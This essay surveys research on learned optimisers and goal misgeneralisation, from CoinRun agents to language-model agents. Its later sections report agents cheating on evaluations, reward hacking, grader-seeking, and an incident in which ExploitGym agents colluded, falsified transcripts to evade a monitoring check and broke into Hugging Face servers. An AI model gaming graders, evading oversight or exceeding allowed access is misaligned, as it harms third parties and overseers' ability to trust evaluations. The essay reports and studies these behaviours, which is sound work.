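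Barnett went further and argued that humans aren't optimisers by the 2019 definition either, since a person making a decision usually considers no more than three or four options and relies on habit for the rest. In that discussion, Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, asked readers to imagine designing a prison for three prisoners. One thinks about escape all day. Another would walk through an open door but never plans to leave. The third lives like the second for 23 hours a day and spends the remaining hour working on an escape. For security, the third prisoner belongs with the first, because either of them could eventually arrange for every layer of security to fail at once. So a system that mostly follows habits could still be dangerous because of a small part that plans.

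### Is this worse than an ordinary mistake?

Machine learning systems have always failed on data unlike their training data, and the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist asked what the idea of learned optimisers added to that. The usual answer is that a pseudo-aligned system keeps its abilities and loses only the right objective. But a simple classifier does the same. If it was trained to recognise doors using only red doors, it may classify a blue door as not a door with complete confidence. It has applied the concept of redness perfectly, but redness was the wrong concept. If that counts as ability carrying over, this failure isn't unique to learned optimisers, because even the simplest systems have always had it.

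Hubinger largely accepted this. He described the 2019 work as a close study of one part of the general problem of robustness. In some failures to generalise, the system's ability carries over but its objective doesn't, and in some of those cases the system is an optimiser. He thought the danger increased with each narrower category, which was the reason for naming the narrowest one.

Shah placed the contribution in the middle group. People had known that a system could keep its abilities while pursuing the wrong thing, but robustness researchers hadn't been separating such failures from incompetence. He admitted the line between the two was blurry.

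Demski answered that a controller with the wrong target reliably pushes the world in some direction, whereas most failures to generalise do not. He conceded that it might seem odd to coin a term for "failures with a large impact". A system that searches is clearly computing something coherent, but it is less obvious why that should be dangerous. A failure that combines search with a large impact is both a distinct phenomenon and a worrying one.

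Demski's answer works best for the classifier, whose mistakes don't normally build on one another. It works less well for errors that all push in the same direction. Suppose a system makes 100 mistakes, each moving some quantity by one unit. If each mistake is equally likely to move it up or down, the quantity typically ends about 10 units from where it started, because most of the mistakes cancel out. If they all move it the same way, it ends 100 units away. A system that also detects when someone has undone its mistake, and makes it again by other means, can do far more damage than either.

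In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski suggests that an explicitly represented goal may make a network's errors serve the same end. If a network has compressed its strategies into a goal plus knowledge about how to reach it, its bad habits would serve that goal. There is little reason to expect this if the network has merely picked up one bad habit and then others. This is a good reason to look for an explicit goal, though Demski didn't think it was enough to make one part of the definition.

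### What the argument needs

In the same essay, Demski argues that a searching system and a non-searching one are equally concerning if they are equally effective, because the consequences are the same. In his view, if systems that don't search turn out to be less dangerous, that only means they are easier to guard against. He also doubts that anyone could say where search ends. Between trying every possibility and looking up the answer in a table, there are shortcuts that guide a search, methods that approach a solution in a few steps, and formulas that give one directly. He proposed including the whole range. The researcher Richard Ngo pointed out that this would include any highly competent policy. Demski then excluded systems that are short-sighted in a suitable sense, such as one that answers each question without regard to what happens afterwards, though he wasn't sure how to define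 that sense.

The later premises of the argument are a firmer test of whether the danger requires search than the word "optimiser" is. Improvement at runtime doesn't require search, since the player with the lever counter improves by adding and subtracting one. Changing the environment doesn't require search either, but it does require steering, or at least an output that affects the world. A chess program that searches millions of positions has almost no effect on its environment if nobody plays its moves.

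Search matters most for the premise about extremes. Not every extreme requires it, since an agent can cut down every tree by chopping as usual. But a robot that had only ever vacuumed floors would need either a lucky generalisation or some way of predicting that a flowerpot would fill its bag before it started collecting potting soil. Search can lead a system to an option that training never rewarded and that no one has seen it take. A system that only follows learned rules reaches just the extremes those rules happen to lead to, although it may have learned habits, such as keeping its battery charged, that are useful for almost any goal.

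So the argument needs steering but doesn't strictly need search. Without search, it loses its main reason for expecting a system to remain competent far outside its training, and that reason matters more as the predicted harm becomes more extreme. It therefore matters whether training produces systems that search.

### The cost of searching

One argument for expecting learned optimisers was that a search procedure is a short description of a complicated policy. Ivan Vendrov challenged this in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), on the grounds that a program's length does not determine how long it takes to run. One of the shortest sorting programs shuffles a list at random until it happens to be in order. Ten different items have 3,628,800 possible orders, so the program would need about that many shuffles on average.

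Human programmers often prefer short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's, but gradient descent adjusts the weights of a network whose computing budget is already fixed. In Vendrov's illustration, that budget is 50 sequential steps of 100 million multiplications each. Any computation used for search is unavailable for producing a better direct response, so he expected training to produce something more like a loose collection of rules of thumb.

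Vendrov limited the claim to comparing candidates, leaving open whether training produces systems that steer. Vendrov also allowed that search might still be favoured in environments with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes, and that future training methods might limit description length more tightly, as the genome does for animals.

Wentworth objected that Vendrov's idea of search was too narrow. Listing possible actions and scoring each one is very inefficient, Wentworth argued, and people who solve hard problems spend most of their effort on subproblems and analogies. Wentworth defined search as anything that takes in a problem from a broad class and returns a good solution. Vendrov thought this made it hard to say what wasn't search, since the standard method for solving simultaneous equations would seem to qualify. The disagreement is partly about what the word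 "search" means, but Wentworth's definition fits the argument about harm better, because that argument depends on the ability to cope with new problems.

Transformers have an additional handicap because information moves only upwards through their layers, which puts a hard limit on the number of consecutive steps behind each prediction (NicholasKees and janus, 2022, *Searching for Search*). A layer can't pass its results back to itself, so if a search has to evaluate positions five times in a row, the network must learn to evaluate positions in five separate places.

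Models that reason at length before answering avoid much of this problem. Such a model writes out its reasoning as text, and all of that text becomes input for the next token. With 50 consecutive steps per token, 10,000 tokens of reasoning allow up to 500,000 consecutive steps. The model uses the same weights for every token, so it doesn't have to learn anything five times. Search also takes up a smaller share of the available computation when that computation grows with the difficulty of the problem. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a language model by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. As training went on, the model's responses grew longer, and it began to re-examine its earlier steps and try alternative approaches without being programmed to.

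That is a good answer to the claim that training won't favour search, but a weaker one to the question about learned objectives. NicholasKees and janus observe that a general-purpose search has to receive its target as an input, because a target built into the procedure would make it useless for anything else. When a reasoning model searches for the solution to an equation, the user has supplied the target. The concern is about what the model would search for when its instructions leave something open, or whether it would follow them at all, and we can't learn either from the fact that it can search.

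### Plans inside networks

If the search happens within the network instead of in text, researchers have to look for it in the activations. A common tool is a probe, a small model trained to predict some fact from the activations. NicholasKees and janus warn that a successful probe may mislead. A probe that seems to detect how safe the king is in a chess network might instead be detecting the number of pieces on the board, which is correlated with king safety. Even if the activations contain the information, the network may not use it. Changing the activations and observing how the network's behaviour changes is a stronger test, although changing one feature can easily disturb others.

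Researchers have often looked for internal search in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them back, so a careless push may make the level unsolvable. *Planning in a Recurrent Neural Network that Plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studies a network with 1.29 million weights and no built-in planner. The network solved more levels when given extra steps to compute before moving, and in difficult positions it sometimes walked in circles, which also gave it more time to compute. The researchers' probes predicted its future actions. When they used the probes to alter its hidden state, its later actions changed accordingly, so the network was using the information the probes detected.

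Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network of the same kind in more detail in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. For each square of the board, they probed for the direction from which the player would later step onto it and the direction in which a box would later leave it. Together, the probe results formed a map of intended routes. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares, much as in bidirectional search. Writing a different route into the activations could make the agent follow it. During training, the network began to form these plans at about the same time as it began to benefit from extra steps.

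Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the neural network of Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess engines, without the engine's hand-written search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* reports that a probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy, in positions where the network found a single best line of play. They also replaced the activations for particular squares with activations from an altered position. Doing this for the square where a later move would land was unusually damaging to the network's choice of its current move. This is strong evidence that the network looks ahead in such positions, but weaker evidence of search, because the network could be following one promising line without comparing it with others.

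In language models, some of the clearest evidence comes from rhyme. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, they found activity corresponding to possible last words, including "rabbit" and "habit". Without intervention, the model ended the line in "rabbit". When they suppressed the activity for "rabbit", it ended the line in "habit", and when they inserted activity for "green", it wrote a different line that led up to "green".

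In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani and colleagues (2025) found that Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from Google, improvised on the same rhyming task instead of planning, choosing the rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. On programming problems, it planned in some cases and improvised in other, similar ones. Training can therefore produce planning, but a model can learn to do a task without it.

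The Sokoban probes found routes and the chess probes found moves. These are parts of plans, whereas a learned objective would be whatever makes the network prefer one plan to another. The experiments on routes and moves changed the plan without isolating what made the network prefer it. In both cases the plans also served the goal that the designers had trained for, so the results can't show a network planning for a different goal.

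The rhyme experiment comes closer, because the last word of the line acts as a target. Changing that word changed the words leading up to it, as one would expect if the model were writing towards it. But the target came from the poem so far and lasted for one line, whereas the argument about harm concerns a target that the system acquires in training and keeps across situations.

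## Evidence from human evolution and small trained agents

Natural selection, an optimisation process of a kind, produced people, who keep some of the same aims all their lives. It favours gene variants whose carriers leave more copies of those variants, either through their own children or through relatives who share them. Biologists call success by this measure inclusive fitness. If selection is the base optimiser and inclusive fitness is the base objective, then human brains are learned optimisers, and whatever people plan for is the learned objective.

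Hubinger and colleagues point out that most organisms, such as plants, only follow rules that selection built into them. People also plan, so they do things with no precedent in evolutionary history, such as building computers. They plan for food, sex and company, but hardly anyone plans to make their genes more common. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) suggests that pursuing a proxy is typical when the objective is hard, because the proxy is often simpler to pursue or gives feedback more often. People learn within hours whether a plan to get food worked, but its effect on their number of descendants takes decades to appear.

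For a long time, people who pursued food, sex and company usually left descendants. People then developed reliable contraception, which lets them have sex without having children. In *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, the blogger dynomight sets out the popular argument that evolution failed to align people with its objective. According to this argument, evolution made certain things feel good because they led to reproduction, but people now do what feels good without maximising reproduction, and birth rates are falling.

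The example of human evolution covers more of the argument's premises than any experiment with small agents. People keep learning after birth while their genes stay the same, and they have changed their own surroundings, for instance by inventing contraceptives. But evolution has no designers and no intended goal. A couple who decide against having children may score badly on inclusive fitness, but they harm nobody, so the example illustrates a gap in scores rather than a bad outcome.

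### Is evolution a good comparison?

Hubinger and colleagues offer the comparison with human evolution only as an "evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)". If humans qualify as an existence proof, then an optimisation process can produce an optimiser with different aims, but we can't tell from one case how often this happens.

Some critics deny that humans are misaligned with evolution. A contributor to the online discussion *are humans misaligned with evolution* calls humanity "an excellent example of inner alignment success", because the species is enormously successful in genetic terms. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* adds that contraception is not new, since something like a condom has existed for at least 5,000 years and many premodern peoples knew of herbal methods.

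Another contributor to the discussion replied that people confuse two concepts that are both called "inclusive fitness". Population size is a doubtful measure of what selection favours. If every family had twice as many children, there would be more people, but no gene variant would become more common relative to its rivals. *The Standard Analogy* replies instead that fitness is not among human motivations, however well the species has done so far. Parental love once served fitness closely, but the connection has weakened in industrial societies, where parents have more ways to put their families' well-being first.

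That reply seems right about motives, because a pseudo-aligned system also scores well until conditions change. The critics have a better case about consequences. Humans have had some form of contraception for thousands of years and are still numerous, so the mismatch has not been a catastrophe, even judged by reproductive success.

A separate objection is that evolution doesn't train brains in the way that gradient descent trains networks. Selection changes genes, which build a brain that then does its own learning, whereas gradient descent directly changes the weights that do the computing. Selection also works on the results of whole lifetimes, while designers can score each action, keep their criteria constant and correct a fault when they notice it. *The Standard Analogy* includes the reply that such differences don't affect the lesson. They don't affect the proof that a mismatch can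 occur, but they do matter for estimating how likely one is in a trained network.

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope objects to using the analogy to predict a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in an AI system's abilities. Those who expect one argue that human abilities grew far faster than evolution could have built them in, and that learned optimisers will outpace gradient descent in the same way. Pope answers that evolution was slow for a special reason. The animals of one generation collectively perform billions of steps of learning, but all of it is lost when they die because only genes pass to the next generation.

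Humans can also pass on what they learn through speech and teaching, which removes a bottleneck in human learning. Gradient descent never had this bottleneck, because each update to the weights carries over to the next. Pope's objection therefore weakens the case for a sudden jump. It doesn't rule out improvement at runtime, and part of his description fits trained networks fairly well, since the bandit-playing networks lost whatever they had learned about a task when their hidden state was reset. A system that could keep notes from one task to the next would be closer to the human case.

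### The coin at the end of the level

Experiments on small agents avoid most of these disputes, because researchers can choose the reward and what changes after training. Langosco and colleagues used CoinRun, a video game in which a program generates each level. The only way to earn points is to reach a coin, which is worth 10. The player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach it.

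An agent was trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, all of which had a coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In the test levels, the coin could be anywhere the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

These failures are hard to count because an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a simple program that always moved right, sometimes jumping. Armstrong and colleagues think the small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in plain view behind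 it.

"Go to the end of the level" could still describe at least two learned goals, moving right or reaching the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested which one the agent had learned by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went straight through every time, so it had learned to move right.

The training method also produced a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and guides changes to the policy. Its estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall, and the presence of a coin on the screen made no significant difference. Training on one correct reward therefore produced two different proxies for the coin.

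### Corners, gems and keys

Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in three other games:

| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin is at the right-hand end | The coin is anywhere | Went to the right-hand end |
| Maze with cheese | The cheese is in the top right corner | The cheese is anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a line | The target is a yellow line | There is a red line and a yellow gem | Usually went to the gem |
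| Keys and chests | There are twice as many chests as keys | There are twice as many keys as chests | Collected every key before opening the last chest |

In the maze with a line, the agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 runs, excluding runs in which the line blocked its way. This is a mistake only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things, and the training mazes were consistent with either goal.

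Keys and chests, a game Barnett proposed in 2019, has a clearer right answer. Opening a chest uses up a key, and only opening chests earns a reward. When keys are scarce, collecting every one increases the reward. When there are ten keys and five chests, five of the keys are useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying. In training, keys had been useful only for opening chests, but the agent pursued them even when they no longer served that purpose.

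An imperfect proxy can survive training. In another version of the cheese maze, the cheese appeared at random within a region around the top right corner. The agent did better in the test as this region grew, but it kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

### Defining goal misgeneralisation

Both teams that named and defined goal misgeneralisation wanted to distinguish it from ordinary incompetence. Langosco and colleagues say it occurs when a policy gets a low reward in new conditions and its path is easier to explain as the pursuit of some goal than as a fixed set of responses. They compare the probability of the path under each explanation. In a simple grid, this method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the target's old location was goal-directed. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and otherwise wandered at random.

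The definition by Shah and colleagues applies to any learning system. They call a model capable of a task in some setting if a small amount of tuning would be enough for it to do the task well there. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does that task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when, in the new setting,

1. the model is capable of the intended goal,
2. its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal, and
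3. its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

Their main example is an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes each episode. In training, it shares the world with an expert that visits the spheres correctly, and it learns to follow the expert. In the test, its partner visits them in a wrong order, and the agent follows anyway. It moves skilfully around obstacles and could visit the spheres in the right order, so this is goal misgeneralisation. When Shah and colleagues turned the agent's view upside down instead, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which is merely incompetence.

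A milder case occurred in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Its prompt contained ten worked examples of arithmetic, each with two unknown quantities that the model had to ask about. When then given 6 + 2, Gopher asked "What's 6?" before answering. This behaviour fits the goal of asking at least one question, although the prompt told it to give the answer once it knew all the values.

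Under this definition, a model doesn't need to represent its goal internally, so Barnett's lander would qualify even though it never searches. Langosco and colleagues likewise write that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation. These experiments therefore support the premise that a trained system can pursue something other than the intended goal, but not the premise that training yields an optimiser in the 2019 sense.

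The reward was correct in all of these games. This distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score by means that defeat the purpose of the measure. The CoinRun agent got a low score in the test levels, so a designer who checked that score would have noticed the problem.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues formally define goal-directedness but not low reward. The choice of comparison matters for any claim about harm. The CoinRun agent did badly compared with an agent that looks for coins, but slightly better than a program that ignores them.

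### Which wrong goal an agent learns

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves that training may lead to goal misgeneralisation whenever the training environment is ambiguous between goals, but it does not show which goal an agent will pursue.

The CoinRun agent may never have learned what a coin is. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested an agent that could call on a second agent that knew how to find randomly placed coins. Asking for help when it was unsure what to do got the agent more coins than acting alone. But it usually asked at the right-hand wall, after it had already missed the coin, and asking at random moments worked better.

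Trinh and colleagues then trained two controllers, directly on the test levels, to decide when to call for help. The controller with access to the screen called for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The controller with access only to the agent's internal representation of the screen called for help 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent, apparently because it was responding to ledges. The researchers conclude that the agent's internal state doesn't seem to represent the coin at all.

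If so, it would be misleading to say that the agent preferred the wall to the coin. Training had never required it to notice coins, because moving right was enough. Such an agent also may not meet Shah and colleagues' condition, since a small amount of tuning might not be enough to teach it what a coin looks like.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* offers better evidence of something like preferences. Its agents learned to reach an object of one colour and shape in a maze, and most then learned to reach a second object. The researchers tested each agent 100 times on every pair of 24 objects. They used some of the results to give each object a rating, like a chess player's, and used the ratings to predict the rest. The ratings correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in about 90% of pairs. The agents' choices were therefore fairly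 consistent, although training had never rewarded this kind of consistency.

The study also found that shape usually mattered more than colour, and that agents kept valuing features of the first object after training on the second. It explains both findings with a model in which each colour and shape has a value, and an object's value is the sum of the two. Training on an object raises the values of its features until the total reaches a target. Features that the network learns more easily get a larger share of the increase.

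Suppose the target is 1 and shape gets four times as much of any increase as colour. Training on red crosses gives "cross" a value of 0.8 and "red" a value of 0.2. If the agent next trains on red rings, they start at 0.2 because they are red, so training adds only the remaining 0.8.

| Training | Cross | Ring | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red crosses | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Red crosses, then red rings | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
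| Red rings only | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

After both stages, the agent in this example would still choose a black cross over a black ring more often than not, even though only rings earned a reward in the second stage. Because red already had some value, the agent would also value rings less than if it had trained on them alone.

In the full model, training on one feature can affect the value of another. The model uses 57 fitted parameters to describe 298 agents, each with 4.8 million weights. When fitted only to agents trained in one stage, it also predicted the choices of agents trained in two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well. All the agents also had the same type of network and were trained with the same method.

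The preference for shape also conflicts with the results of Langosco and colleagues, whose agent chose the yellow gem over the red line in 89% of runs. Both studies used image-processing networks trained on mazes with the same algorithm. Predicting which proxy an agent will pursue seems to require data from very similar agents.

### How much variety prevents the error

When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of CoinRun's training levels, the agents missed it much less often in the test. Randomising its position in more levels helped further.

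In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three similar games and varied the share of training levels in which the proxy and the true goal led to different behaviour. In a version of the cheese maze and in keys and chests, agents kept pursuing the proxy until this share reached about 10%. In a maze where the cheese usually sat on a dish, they stopped pursuing it at about 1%.

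Rare exceptions can fail to correct an agent because they have little effect on its average score. Suppose that scores range from 0 to 1 and that the proxy fails in 1% of training levels. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly loses at most 0.01 from its average score. If training stops once the average is within 0.01 of the best possible, it can end with this agent. If every level were one of the exceptions, the same agent could score close to 0.

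Their remedy is to concentrate training on the levels where the agent has the most to gain. An agent's regret on a level is the best possible score minus the agent's score. If its regret is at most 0.01 on its worst level, its average regret is at most 0.01 on any mixture of those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods that find high-regret levels and replay them. Some of the methods also edit these levels to make new ones. In their version of the cheese maze, all of the methods worked when only 1% of levels were exceptional.

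The strongest method worked in all three games, even when the exceptional levels were extremely rare, but it relied on a program that calculated the best possible score for each level. In the keys and chests game, it did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate that score. The approach also assumes that training can reach the exceptional levels and that the reward in them is correct. Designers could not expect either for a situation nobody had imagined.

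Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct the goal after training instead. Their agent explored 50 of the new CoinRun levels without any reward and used what it saw to produce two candidate goals, which corresponded to getting the coin and going right. After a person chose between them, further training raised its success rate from 59.13% to 71.70%. An agent that pursued the average of both goals, with no human choice, reached 65.42%. The company that owns the method published these results, and the paper reports no other test of it.

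### What the small agents could do with a wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal could use its abilities to "visit arbitrarily bad states", whereas an incompetent agent can only cause accidents. They cite a result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, but it depends on a trade-off between the proxy and something people value. CoinRun has no such trade-off, and the most an agent can lose there is a 10-point coin.

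The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained were also unable to learn at runtime. Their networks processed one image at a time and kept no activations between steps, so passing the coin a hundred times could not have changed how they responded to it. The agents also had little power over their environment. In keys and chests, an agent could use up keys and open chests, but it couldn't make more keys or prevent anyone from ending the game. The tree-harvesting agent changed its surroundings far more, but it was still in training at the time.

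The agent that followed its partner between the spheres came closest to combining a wrong goal with learning at runtime. It learned a new route in each episode by watching its partner, so it took a wrong route when the partner did. It kept following even though each mistake brought a negative reward, which it received as part of its input. Its skill at following left it with a lower score than the 0 or 1 an agent would usually have got by doing nothing or moving at random, but its losses stopped when the episode ended.

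## Evidence from language-model agents

Unlike the small game-playing agents, a language model connected to tools can learn at runtime and change its surroundings. It learns from the results of its actions, which go into its context, and it changes its surroundings by writing commands that a computer carries out. Developers call such a model an agent. It acts, reads the results and acts again, sometimes for days, while its weights stay fixed. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, warns that agents can use their tools to cheat on tests of their abilities.

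Suppose a shop asks an agent to run its social media account and get as many replies as possible. The agent writes a post, people respond, and the agent receives the number of replies as text. It takes that number into account when it writes the next post. The model now affects its own future inputs, even though its training ended months ago.

*Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) defines in-context reward hacking as a language model optimising an objective at runtime and causing harmful side effects. Its leading example is an agent that rereads its earlier posts and makes them more controversial, which raises both engagement and toxicity.

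They distinguish two ways this can happen. In output refinement, the agent keeps improving its output, such as a post. In policy refinement, it changes its approach, often because something has blocked it. For example, an agent that can't pay a bill because the account is short of money might transfer some from another account without being told to.

Output refinement can change an output greatly through a series of small steps. Suppose that adding a fact to a post brings in 2 more replies and adding an insult brings in 5. An agent that tries both in each round and keeps the version that gets more replies will have added ten insults after ten rounds. A tester who looked only at the first draft would have found none. Unlike best-of-n sampling, which draws all its candidates from the same source, output refinement starts each round from the last round's winner, so the posts can drift well away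 from anything the model would write at its first attempt.

Policy refinement matters more for the argument about harm because it introduces kinds of action that the designers may not have considered. The agent changes its policy at runtime, but its readiness to do so could come from training or from a prompt that encourages it.

### Cheating on tests

Much of the later evidence comes from programming and computer security, where a program can check the agent's work and the agent can sometimes access that program.

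Britain's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in its own security tests, described in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. Models had to find a "flag", a hidden string of characters, inside a simulated computer system, under rules about which parts they could attack. Every model tried to cheat some of the time, although none had been prompted to. They searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that weren't the target, and probed the scoring software for the answer. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models and that one of them, GPT-5.4, had a cheating rate of 14.1%.

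These agents found their particular shortcuts at runtime. More capable models didn't cheat more often, and AISI infers that the details of a model's training have a large effect on how much it cheats. In one case, AISI had accidentally set an impossible task. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems, and set off a security alert.

An agent that breaks a rule may have misunderstood it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) is a set of tasks designed to check this. It leaves the solution or the hidden tests where an agent can find them, so any access to those files is definitely cheating, though an agent might also cheat in ways the benchmark can't detect. It also varies the instructions, from a general request not to cheat to a ban on using a known weakness. Cheating that stops once the instructions are clear was probably encouraged by a vague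 prompt, while cheating that continues can't be explained that way.

*SpecBench* (2026) summarises two earlier studies of reward hacking. *EvilGenie* (2025) let agents tamper with the tests for programming problems, and found that a language model judging the results caught more reward hacking than an extra set of hidden tests. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that cheating in 1% of a model's initial training examples was enough to prime it for catastrophic reward hacking during later reinforcement learning.

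Anthropic's main study of the subject is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues. They told a model about ways to cheat at programming tasks, either in its prompt or through documents added to its training, and then rewarded it on tasks where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat. It also began to misbehave in unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging code meant for safety research, although nobody had trained it or asked it to do so. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable on those tasks, it still cheated but misbehaved much less in other tests.

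*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) adapts this design to four smaller models and 1,461 programming tasks. The reward comes from a leaky checker, which solutions can pass by cheating, while a strict checker is used only for auditing. If 90% of a model's solutions passed the leaky checker and 40% passed the strict one, at least 50% of all its solutions would have passed only because of the leak.

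Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, relaying an October 2026 Fortune article, reports that Anthropic has also tested whether rewarding a model for shortcuts affects its behaviour in computer security tasks. After being repeatedly rewarded for exploiting known loopholes, a model was more willing to break rules in new simulations, and in one exercise it attacked systems outside its task to get the answers.

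### Following the grader

A model can cheat from habit, without having any objective about its score. For example, it might have learned to skip difficult tests, and do so whether or not this raises its score. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for a more general tendency. They call a model reward-seeking if it forms an idea of what its grader rewards and changes its behaviour to match. In one of their examples, a user asks for a random odd number, a stray block of data mentions a grader that rewards even ones, and the model answers 4.

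To measure this tendency, they took two copies of a model and trained them on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward a certain style of code, while the company's leadership prefers the opposite style. The other copy learned the reverse. Neither style was better than the other. Then

grader gap = how often the first copy uses the style − how often the second copy uses it

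If the first copy uses the style 70% of the time and the second 25%, the gap is 45 percentage points. A model that sided with the leadership would have a negative gap, and one unaffected by either would have a gap of zero. The comparison matters because a single copy might change its style simply from exposure to so much text about it.

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved during reinforcement learning and before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as training went on. The gap stayed near zero when they set two other authorities against each other, such as users and the leadership. They also tested whether a model would keep a promise not to use a forbidden tool when the task required that tool. The later version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded than the earlier version's did.

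As a check, they measured an open model, gpt-oss-120b, before and after another team had trained it to reward hack. The gap rose from 33 to 86 points. It changed much less in a second model, which had learned to reward hack less strongly.

This is the closest any of these studies comes to isolating a learned objective. It also shows why training might produce that objective. Unlike the two objectives in the red-door maze, "do what the user asked" and "do what the grader rewards" earn the same reward only if the grader makes no mistakes. Whenever the grader rewards cheating, the second objective earns more, so training favours it.

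The result is limited because the versions of o3 were unfinished and most of the measurements concern coding style. A model might also pursue reward only as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification, and Højmark and colleagues say that their definition doesn't distinguish this from pursuing reward for its own sake.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given weakness in software. As in the British tests, success meant capturing a flag. Each agent was told to use only the given weakness and warned that it would fail if it used another method. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access.

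*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. They took no payment, but OpenAI could redact what they published.

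On 8 July, one agent concluded that its task was impossible because the weakness it had to use could never reveal the flag. It had noticed that it could leave short messages in a shared system for software packages, so it asked for ideas there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours the agents had also worked out how to calculate the flags. They could have submitted them and received a perfect score, because OpenAI's scorer checked only the flags. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check their transcripts and fail any agent that had got the flag by the wrong method. They spent the next few days trying to defeat that transcript check.

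One agent with a large budget took over the first agent's notes and handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents tried to replace the programs they had to attack with easier ones. Others looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts, and about 7% of the agents Wijk and colleagues studied succeeded on a small scale. This work led to the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents hoped the company had records of earlier ExploitGym runs, which might reveal how the scorer worked.

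On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and the next day agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. About 700 took part. Of the 533 active on the message board during the main period of the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Many agents stopped running early on 12 July, probably because something outside the test ended their runs, and Hugging Face locked the rest out on 13 July.

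The agents' reasons for joining are harder to establish than their actions. Wijk and colleagues had language models read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and label every motive the agents expressed.

| Motive expressed on joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
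| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive for about 60 of them, and solutions or earlier records for about 30. This differs from the first accounts: Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models were looking for answers to the test, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) still describes looking up solutions as a main motive. The two motives overlap, since the same records could contain either. But OpenAI found that most agents already had the right flag, so Wijk and colleagues are probably right that the scorer mattered more.

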